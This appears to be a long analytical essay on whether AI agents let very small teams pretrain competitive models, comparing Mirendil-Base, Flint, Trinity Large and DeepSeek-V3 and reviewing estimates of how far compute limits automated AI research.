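Several proposals from 2026 would replace some of this guesswork with regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic published a first set of its own numbers. To have such figures verified, it also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

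The first measure is the most relevant to team size because it could show agents moving from assisting researchers to directing the work. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. A trend in a new measure is a weak basis for predicting a date, especially since the remaining tasks may be the hardest. Figures on compute allocation would help assess Tadepalli's argument if they separated experiments from final training runs and customer use, and included data from before October 2025.

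Records of how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would also help. They would show whether coding has shrunk to a sixth of the working day or grown to fill most of it, and therefore how easily code replaces other research work there. Kwa also wants better measures of output, since some lines of code represent much more output than others.

Another proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital:

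capital share = R&D compute ÷ (R&D compute + research staff)

Both inputs are measured in dollars, and the chips that run agents count as compute. If a laboratory replaces researchers with agents, it spends less on wages and more on chips, so compute's share of spending rises. Greenblatt's formula is a useful baseline because a company that followed it and minimized its costs would spend 45% on compute however productive its researchers became. A sustained rise would suggest that compute was replacing people's work, but it could also have other causes, such as larger experiments to prepare for a larger model.

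The capital share doesn't measure the number of people, though. A laboratory that spends $1 billion each on research staff and compute has a capital share of 50%. If it later spends $2 billion on staff and $18 billion on compute, the share rises to 90%, which looks like heavy automation, but the payroll has doubled. To find out whether teams are shrinking, an outsider would also need to know how many people work on each model and for how long, and the large laboratories don't publish that.

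## Small teams that have trained large models

Some small companies, unlike the large laboratories, publish the size of the team behind a model. On 21 October 2026, the San Francisco start-up Mirendil announced in *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team* that one researcher had pretrained a coding model with 100 to 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. The compute cost less than $10 million, and AI agents wrote more than 99% of the code.

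Three weeks later, Mirendil (2026) concluded that once agents take over the practical side of research, a small headcount no longer limits what a company can make. The model, Mirendil-Base, supports a narrower conclusion, that one expert with agents can probably do the engineering for a competent base model inside a company that already has money, chips and experienced colleagues.

### What the researcher and the agents did

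Mirendil made the task harder than necessary, according to *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜. The project started from an empty code repository, and the researcher couldn't use an existing pretraining framework or inherit anyone's code. The researcher and the agents built the training infrastructure, architecture, training algorithm and data pipeline themselves. They used general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch and JAX and consulted popular open-source projects as examples.

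Mirendil used only public data, mostly code from GitHub, web pages and published datasets. It bought no data and used neither distillation nor synthetic data, which is text that another model has written for training. Avoiding distillation matters because a team can acquire much of a stronger model's ability by distilling it, without being good at pretraining. But by 2026 people had posted a great deal of AI-written code on GitHub, so Mirendil-Base probably still learned from other models' output.

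The researcher decided what to try, which results to trust and when to step in, while the agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures. Mirendil credits the model's efficiency to a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mixture and faster kernels. It would help to know which of those ideas came from the researcher, because agents working alone have been weak at choosing research directions but much better at tuning.

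The share of code that agents wrote doesn't measure how much judgement people supplied. Someone who writes no code can still supply most of it by picking the architecture, throwing out misleading results and stopping a failing run. A count of interventions would be more informative, and the alignment research organization Resolution gave one for a different project. Its agents spent a week in September translating a 1964 geometry theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that the agents produced about 600,000 lines for an estimated $135,000 in token costs, and that a researcher intervened at about 30 points.

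That is roughly four interventions a day, in a project where software could check every step of the proof. No program could check whether Mirendil's data mixture was good, so its researcher may well have had to intervene more often.

The $10 million cost figure is unusually complete, though it leaves out salaries. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, it covers the agents' usage, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final run. At $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for about 2,000 chips running for the whole three and a half months. If all of it had gone into the final run, at 25% utilisation, the run would have used about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This upper limit also matters for laws that apply above a set amount of training compute.

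### What a code-prediction score measures

Mirendil tested the model on seven outside code repositories that their owners published after its training, so it couldn't have memorized them. The test measures how well a model predicts code. At each point in a file, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the score is:

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes)

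A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. EconoTimes lists these averages:

| Model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Post-trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Yes |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | No |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | No |

At 0.222 bits per byte, the model gives a 40-character line of code a probability of about 1 in 470, compared with about 1 in 210 for Kimi K3 and about 1 in 840 for DeepSeek's base model. The model ranks second of the three, which is a good result for a first model.

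But the ranking probably overstates how good Mirendil-Base is. 字母榜 points out that post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting text. Kimi K3's true lead is therefore likely larger than it looks, and some of Mirendil-Base's advantage over GLM-5.3 may have the same cause. Mirendil-Base is also a specialized model, while the other developers had to devote part of their training to everything else their models do. Any model that finished training earlier was also trained on less code written with the newest libraries.

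Predicting code is also different from writing software that works. The test always gives the model the real code up to the point it has to predict, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions. But an engineer has to read a vague bug report, find the right file, change it and run the tests, and an early error can spoil everything after it.

Results from other companies show that models can predict code about equally well but differ widely in how well they complete tasks as agents. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the base versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Flash score 0.203 and 0.206 bits per byte on private code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks through a computer's command line, Nemotron scores 56.4 according to Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*,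 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 82.7 according to Ornith (2026). The test settings may have differed, but post-training is a more likely reason for a gap of 26 points.

The comparison also omits frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies don't release their base models, so nobody outside them can compare Mirendil-Base with those models on this measure.

### Fern, the usable version

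Mirendil has since post-trained Mirendil-Base into Fern, a model for coding and AI research. Fern accepts up to 10 million tokens at once, or nearly 500,000 lines of code, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). A researcher could give it several days of an agent's logs and ask what went wrong, though Fern might not find the relevant line. At the time of that article, Mirendil had done a basic check with RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, and promised the full results later.

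Outsiders have had little chance to test Fern. EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) noted on 13 November that access was still "coming soon". The first version had received only a short round of post-training, so early tests might understate what the base model can support.

Mirendil's headcount of one for Fern covers only pretraining. The company writes that "we" post-trained the model but doesn't say how many people that was. The number could be much larger than one, judging by the information company Thomson Reuters, which skipped pretraining and adapted two open-weight Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters. Its *Thomson Technical Report* puts the team at no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, who worked for three months with at most 368 chips. They collected data on a large scale and developed new training methods,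 so a company with simpler aims might need fewer people. Still, a start-up that reports only its pretraining staff may be leaving out the larger group.

### The people behind the one researcher

About 20 people work at Mirendil, including former staff of Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The founders have spent years on the problem the single researcher had to solve. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta helped lead pretraining and reasoning work on mathematics and code for Google's Gemini models, according to *Mirendil: Building the system that builds systems* (Hamid, 2026). Hamid is an investor in the company and has an incentive to praise them, but other people can check whether they held these jobs. At Anthropic, Mehta built the first version of an internal platform for automating AI research.

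People who start with an empty repository inherit no code, but they still remember what they learned elsewhere. Someone who knows which architectures failed at Google can avoid weeks of experiments without copying any code. The founders left Anthropic in December 2025. If the three-and-a-half-month project ended shortly before the announcement, it began in early July, so the company had about six months beforehand to discuss and try out ideas.

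The researcher also did not have to find the chips. Under a contract lasting several years, Google Cloud rents the company both Google-designed and Nvidia chips, so Google's staff build and repair the machines. Mirendil also makes Lor, a platform that runs hundreds of agents for days at a time, and uses it every day. If the researcher relied on an early version of Lor, the colleagues who built it also contributed to the model.

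The company has announced $1.2 billion in funding across two rounds. Mirendil-Base would have used less than 1% of that, but the $200 million the company had raised by June let it risk $10 million on an experiment that might fail. A lone researcher with a $10 million grant could not have paid for a second attempt.

The number of people behind Mirendil-Base depends on who is counted. One person directed the project, perhaps 20 people inside the company made it possible, and thousands more wrote the libraries, papers and public code that it used. Becker and Murphy would count all of them as the team. For an employer deciding how many pretraining engineers to hire, the first number is still the most useful, as long as the other people's help and work are available.

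### Flint

Another start-up, Recursive, released a coding model on the same day as Mirendil's announcement. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Yuandong Tian, a former Meta researcher. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a model with 40 billion parameters that a "small team of people and agents" built from scratch in under four months. It doesn't give the number of people on the team.

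The work was a practical test of the Eureka Machine, Recursive's automated research system, which helped with nearly every part of the project, from data to the software that runs the finished model. Constantin (2026) makes a stronger claim than Recursive does in the headline *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, since a system can help with nearly every part of a project and still leave people most of the difficult decisions.

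Flint is much smaller than Mirendil-Base and runs on a laptop. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its network is divided into specialized parts, called experts, and only a few process each token. Flint has 256 experts and uses six for each token, plus one that is always used, so only about 2.5 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Because training compute depends on active parameters, a model like this takes far less compute to train than its total size suggests.

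Flint is especially useful as evidence because people can test it. *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026) reports that its weights are free to download and use commercially. Recursive itself reports that Flint scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The company compares Flint mainly with other models of modest size, and says that it leads mixture-of-experts models below 50 billion parameters at agentic coding. Leading that group is much easier than leading at the frontier, but Flint's results show how a finished model performs on actual tasks, which a code-prediction score can't.

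### Small teams with less help from agents

Comparing Mirendil's one researcher with a small team that did similar work without AI agents, or with weaker ones, isolates the agents' effect better than the common comparison with the hundreds of researchers at a large laboratory.

Arcee, an American start-up of about 30 people, released Trinity Large in January 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Arcee trained it and three smaller models in six months, and put the cost of the whole effort at about $20 million, including salaries. Its engineers had access to the coding assistants of 2025, but the company didn't present the project as a test of what agents could do. Arcee also had outside help from Prime Intellect, which provided the computing cluster, and DatologyAI, which prepared the data.

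If all 30 of Arcee's staff worked on the models for six months, the effort took 180 person-months. Mirendil's one researcher spent three and a half months, a 51-fold reduction. Counting all 20 of Mirendil's staff brings its total to 70 person-months, and the reduction is only 2.6-fold. Neither ratio is a fair estimate, because Arcee's staff also did post-training and built three other models, and many of Mirendil's were presumably busy with other projects. But the result depends so much on who is counted that "one researcher" is not a reliable measure of uplift.

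DeepSeek was larger and came closer to the frontier. Its December 2024 model, DeepSeek-V3, had about 200 credited contributors and 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks, though OpenAI's newer o1 was better at reasoning. DeepSeek said the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not its earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the full compute cost would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

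That makes Mirendil's total of under $10 million impressive, but DeepSeek had published its methods almost two years earlier, so anyone building a large mixture-of-experts model now can read them. Magic, another start-up, reports matching the code prediction of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about $0.5 million of training compute, so low costs alone aren't evidence of a small staff or the use of agents.

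In 2021, two volunteers, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, produced GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, without AI agents. They used a public dataset from the open research group EleutherAI and free chips from Google. GPT-J performed about as well as the similarly sized version of OpenAI's GPT-3, but the full GPT-3, from a year earlier, was almost 30 times as large. So even then, a tiny team could build a model some way behind the frontier. One person now seems able to manage a larger and more complex system.

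The table compares the four main cases. The compute figures for Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V3 use the standard approximation that training takes six operations per active parameter per token.

| | Mirendil-Base | Flint | Trinity Large | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released or announced | October 2026 | October 2026 | January 2026 | December 2024 |
| People | 1 researcher, in a company of about 20 | "Small team", number undisclosed | Company of about 30, plus partners | About 200 credited |
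| Time | 3.5 months, pretraining only | Under 4 months | 6 months, for four models | Under 2 months of pretraining; whole project undisclosed |
| Cost | Under $10 million for all compute; salaries undisclosed | Undisclosed | About $20 million, including salaries and the other models | $5.6 million for the final run; research undisclosed |
| Total parameters | 100–500 billion | 40 billion | 400 billion | 671 billion |
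| Training compute | At most about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Undisclosed | About 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Role of AI agents | Over 99% of code | Helped with nearly every part | Not a stated aim | Little, given the date |
| Outside testing | None known | Possible, since the weights are public | Possible, since the weights are public | Extensive |
| Distance from the frontier | Unknown; second to Kimi K3 at predicting code | Competes with other small models | Level with open models six to nine months older, by Arcee's tests | Close, but behind in reasoning |

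The two projects that relied most on agents have also had the least outside testing so far, partly because they are newer. Researchers have had two years to examine DeepSeek-V3 and only weeks to try Flint. The evidence for the strongest claims about small teams therefore comes mainly from the companies making those claims.

Mirendil-Base and DeepSeek-V3 may have used similar amounts of training compute, though Mirendil-Base had a single researcher and DeepSeek-V3 had perhaps 200 people. DeepSeek's staff were working close to the best models of their day and had to invent some of the methods that others now copy. Mirendil hasn't yet shown that its model is close to the best of 2026. Interconnects' rule of thumb is that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, which could explain a good part of the difference in team size, apart from any help from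 agents.

### The attempts that nobody announces

Companies publish the projects that worked. A small team whose model turns out badly has little reason to write about it, and its investors may prefer that it doesn't. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, describes a pattern it considers common in its guide *The Smol Training Playbook*. A team gets a hundred chips for three months and picks a model size more or less arbitrarily. Six months later the budget is gone and the model "sits unused because nobody ever asked why".

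If 40 small teams each spend $10 million and four of them produce a good model, readers see four announcements, each with a cost of $10 million. But the teams together spent $400 million, or $100 million per success, which is closer to what an investor should expect to pay for a good model. Nobody knows the real success rate, and it may be much higher than one in ten for people with the experience of Mirendil's founders.

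Selection can happen within a project as well. A company can count only the time after an idea begins to work, leaving out the months before, or publish the test on which its model ranks second and omit the one on which it ranks ninth. Mirendil also has a commercial interest in reporting that one researcher was enough, because it sells Lor, which lets other companies work the way Mirendil says it does. The $1 billion round came three weeks after the report. None of this is evidence that Mirendil reported selectively, but it is a reason to want more than the company's own account.

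If Mirendil's report is accurate, it is possible for one researcher to direct such a project, even if many others have failed without reporting it. Unreported failures would still affect estimates of how often it works and whether an ordinary engineer could do it. 字母榜 considers Mirendil's people among the most able in Silicon Valley and leaves open whether anyone else could repeat their method.

A fair test would give several comparable researchers the same chips and deadline, let only half of them use agents, and publish every result. Nobody is likely to run it at $10 million per researcher. Mirendil could run a cheaper test by having a second researcher repeat the project from an empty repository and publishing a log of each time that researcher stepped in. If the second attempt needed three people or took a year, the first would look more like the result of one person's talent.

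Mirendil has partly reduced the problem of hidden failures by announcing its next two models before they were done, so outsiders will know about either model even if it disappoints. In October, Mirendil-Base-Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, was about 80% of the way through training. Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, was only 19% through, but its score had almost caught up with Large's. Mirendil hasn't said how many people are working on them.

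## Estimates of how far compute limits a small team

Mirendil spent less than $10 million on compute for its model. That would last a little over two hours at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. Agents can give a small team much more labour than its staff could provide alone, so its prospects depend on whether extra labour can make up for having fewer chips. The main attempt to measure this at AI companies produced two opposite results.

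### How well labour replaces chips

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, a laboratory needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

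The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input a laboratory has, and economists therefore call it a constant-elasticity production function:

research output = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is labour (including agents), and a is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). Greenblatt's formula for software progress is a version of this with a weight of 0.45 on compute.

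The table gives both inputs equal weight. Its second column describes a laboratory that gets 100 times the labour but keeps the same number of chips. At σ = 2, for example, the formula averages the square roots of 1 and 100 to get 5.5, then squares that to get about 30. The other columns describe a small team with 1% of a rival's compute.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour and the same chips | Output with a rival's labour but 1% of its chips | Labour needed to match the rival with 1% of its chips |
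|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 3.7% of the rival's | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 10 times | 10% | 100 times the rival's |
| 2 | 30 times | 30% | 3.6 times the rival's |

At σ = 0.7, extra labour can raise output at most about fivefold if the number of chips stays the same. A team with 1% of its rival's chips therefore can't exceed about 5% of the rival's output, even with unlimited agents. At σ = 2, it could match the rival's output with a few times the rival's labour, provided the rival didn't also add agents.

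### Opposite answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wanted to do. In that case, σ is the slope of this line:

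ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computation and employees at 2.58, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. As computation became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that computation and employees looked like strong substitutes.

The second version of the estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. That number depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train the model. If both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Better algorithms don't increase the number either, because they make the experiments and the main training run more efficient by the same proportion.

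This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell, while the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose relative to wages because frontier models grew so fast. In both versions, compute took a growing share of spending. If the companies were buying FLOP, they were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes. If they were buying frontier experiments, they were paying more and more for something they apparently couldn't replace with staff. So the answer depends on whether researchers need to test ideas at nearly full size or can learn enough from small models.

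Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. Accounting for the size of the frontier model completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

The second version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show how companies change that number when prices change. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, about nine times as much went to other R&D as to final runs, instead of a third as much. The two sources probably define training differently, but the gap is large, and this ratio is the most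 important one in the analysis.

The other data are rough too. The headcounts include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. When they calculated the price of compute another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 implies that labour and compute are substitutes, while 0.89 implies that they are complements. With equal weights and the same amount of compute, 100 times the labour yields 35 times the output at 2.58 and 7 times at 0.89.

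Both of them later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what the teams achieve. Using AI labour would make the experiment cheaper. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

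In the second version, the limit depends on a team's compute relative to the size of the model it is building. A team with 1% of the leader's chips, building a model that takes 1% of the compute, can run as many nearly full-size experiments as the leader can. It runs short only if it tries to build a model as large as the leader's. If this version is right, a shortage of chips mostly keeps small teams from competing at the frontier, and does much less to stop them building smaller models.

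### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company and that every copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual pace, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies.

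Most of the five expected the time needed for experiments to be the main limit. One said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Overall, they thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two years, and the most optimistic expected sixty years of progress to take three. A third expected the first three years of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. That slowdown would make sense if the gains that need little compute ran out early.

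With equal weights and fixed chips, 900 times the labour would give about 4.5 times the output at σ = 0.7, 30 times at σ = 1 and 240 times at σ = 2. All five researchers gave estimates below 30, so they seem to have thought of labour and compute as complements. The comparison is loose because some progress comes from growth in compute, which would have continued at the same pace anyway. The interviewers also found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and nobody had yet seen agents do much research.

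The interviews better show where labour can replace chips. Extra labour would help small experiments most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. Researchers could also catch mistaken assumptions before a run, stop unpromising runs early and choose better experiments. Estimates of how much better design would speed up experimental work ranged from 10% to fivefold. One researcher said that talent limits fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) more than compute does. That favours a small team that starts from an open-weight model over one that does its own pretraining.

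But the result of a small experiment may not hold for a large model. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A team that had only enough compute to test the method on GPT-2 might have dropped it.

### The case against a hard limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is a weaker limit than such interviews suggest. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more hardware. The value of 0.7 for σ comes from a study of American manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varies much less than it would if AI agents multiplied a laboratory's labour a hundredfold. Manufacturing also has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size.

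Estimates that cover longer periods tend to find a higher σ, possibly because companies reorganize to use whichever input has become plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. They might also be smarter than the people they replaced, as well as more numerous, and studies of factories don't measure the effect of a comparable gain in workers' ability. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

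The main disagreement is again about the size of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that those get bigger as the models do. Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. It argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were essential, but that it did not.

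That is a good argument about the world as a whole, but a weaker one about individual companies. A laboratory whose research budget grew as fast as its training runs could have kept doing the same number of large experiments throughout the decade. Many companies increased their budgets enormously, so past progress doesn't show how they would have managed with a fixed supply of chips.

A stronger argument against a low σ for raw compute is historical. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff at the leading laboratories recently grew two- to threefold. If chips and researchers were strong complements, the companies should by now have more chips than their researchers can use, but they keep asking for more. Measuring compute by the number of frontier experiments it can run also resolves this puzzle, because that number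 has grown much less, if at all.

Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, 100 times the labour produces 6 to 10 times the output on the same chips, so AI labour could speed up research a great deal before compute became the limit. A small team would still struggle at the frontier. If σ is 0.83, a team with 1% of its rival's chips could not produce more than about a third of the rival's output, however much labour it had. If σ is 1, it would need 100 times the rival's labour to match the rival's output.

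*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It points out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if laboratories had a tenth as many researchers, which suggests that adding labour could speed it up a lot. But the formula predicts a dramatic slowdown even when labour and compute are complements. At σ = 0.7, a tenth of the labour would reduce output to 24% of its current level, while ten times the labour would raise it 2.4-fold. The expected slowdown is therefore weak evidence that adding many more researchers would greatly speed up progress.

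Small experiments may also be getting less informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, that compounds to 16-fold for a large run and 3.4-fold for a small one. A team with few chips would benefit less from the field's new methods, and its own tests might miss some of the best ones. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were looking for them, and a small team could use agents to look for methods that suit small models.

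Some limits would remain even if chips were free. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each one shorter. Agents also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Researchers could test this by having larger and larger groups of agents work on NanoGPT for a fixed time and seeing when adding more stops helping. A small team could use the results to decide how many agents to pay for.

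### Why leading costs more than following

A frontier lab has to pay for experiments that fail, and its competitors eventually learn much of what it discovers. A competitor that already knew the final recipes for OpenAI's 2024 models could have trained them for roughly $500 million, a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year.

No real follower knows that much. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, about $32 million of it on final runs, and that Z.ai spent $216 million, about $27 million of it on final runs. Each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI did, but most of that spending still went to something other than the models they released.

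MiniMax's larger share for final runs suggests that it needed less exploration than the others. It may also have had outside help, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But about 40% of its spending on final runs went to one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is probably slightly too low, because they couldn't remove the experiments behind those models from the total. Still, MiniMax may have skipped fewer experiments than its overall share suggests.

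Spending on frontier compute has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026, enough to rent about 2.9 million chips for the whole year at $2 per chip-hour. Many of its chips serve customers, but if half the money went to R&D, and final training runs took the same share as in 2024, those runs would cost about $2.4 billion in total. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but a single frontier run could plausibly cost $1 billion.

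To finish a $1 billion run in three months, a developer would need to rent about 230,000 chips at once, for $11 million a day. Mirendil's $1 billion funding round would cover one such run but none of the experiments needed to design it. If final runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI, the whole programme would cost $10 billion.

A team with that much money might still have trouble finding the chips. In July 2026, OpenAI described "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". Long contracts and large deposits favour companies that already have revenue. A team following the leaders can avoid much of this difficulty by building a smaller model, or by waiting until better methods and cheaper chips lower the cost.

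### Agents need chips too

The estimates so far treat extra labour as free, but AI agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, so the growth doesn't show that agents now use most of the chips. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, the experiments cost far more than running the agents.

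Chan and colleagues estimate how much labour a developer's chips could supply if AI matched top human researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. A team with a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity could run between 2,000 and 200,000.

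At that point, even a small team would have more researchers than it could find experiments for. But the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that no capacity is needed to serve customers. Current agents aren't at expert level, and a difficult project can use many more tokens than those tasks did.

The compute needed to run agents can also limit a team. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Tadepalli, whose earlier analysis credited R&D compute with much of Anthropic's acceleration, models research as many tasks that complement each other, some share of which AI can do. In this model, making AI capable of more tasks spreads the same chips over more work without adding any AI labour.

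Suppose five researchers have enough chips to run agents that do the work of 15 people. If the agents can handle 60% of the tasks, the team produces as much as about 18 people, according to Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61. At 75%, output reaches 20. If the agents learn to do 90%, output stays at 20, because the team doesn't have enough chips for the agents to do all that work well, and the researchers take some of it back. To get beyond 20, the team needs more chips or agents that do more with each chip.

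Tadepalli estimates that this kind of efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back a self-sustaining acceleration. It was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. The estimate excludes compute for experiments, and including it would make chips even scarcer.

A small team must therefore split its budget between agents and experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that it makes sense to run zero copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best people's. If chips are the limit and the team already has more good ideas than it can test, an agent that only adds ideas uses compute that could have tested one. That conclusion is too strong for agents that also write code, fix failed runs and cut waste, because that work makes the remaining chips more productive.

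OpenAI's work shows how an agent can save more compute than it uses. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol found several of the improvements that let the company get more output from the same hardware, some of them without human help. A 1% saving is worth far more to a company serving more than a billion people than to a small team with a small budget. A small team that rents its agents from OpenAI also benefits from the company's savings only when OpenAI lowers its prices.

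## How quickly a fixed capability becomes cheaper to reach

A shortage of chips matters much less to a team that only wants a model as good as last year's best. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, and each dollar buys more calculations as chips improve.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If a new method reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the gain probably comes from better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

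For a follower, the useful measure is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this minimum fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older, widely used estimate is threefold a year, but it covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with results ranging from no fall to 50-fold depending on the models used. Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

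The estimates differ so much because few models have known training compute. MIRI takes one capability level at a time, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. For some levels, the line is drawn through only two or three models, and the estimated fall in required compute ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments on the full version of the post called the method unreliable for this reason. But the critic also forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in the following year, so the two sides mostly disagreed about the method.

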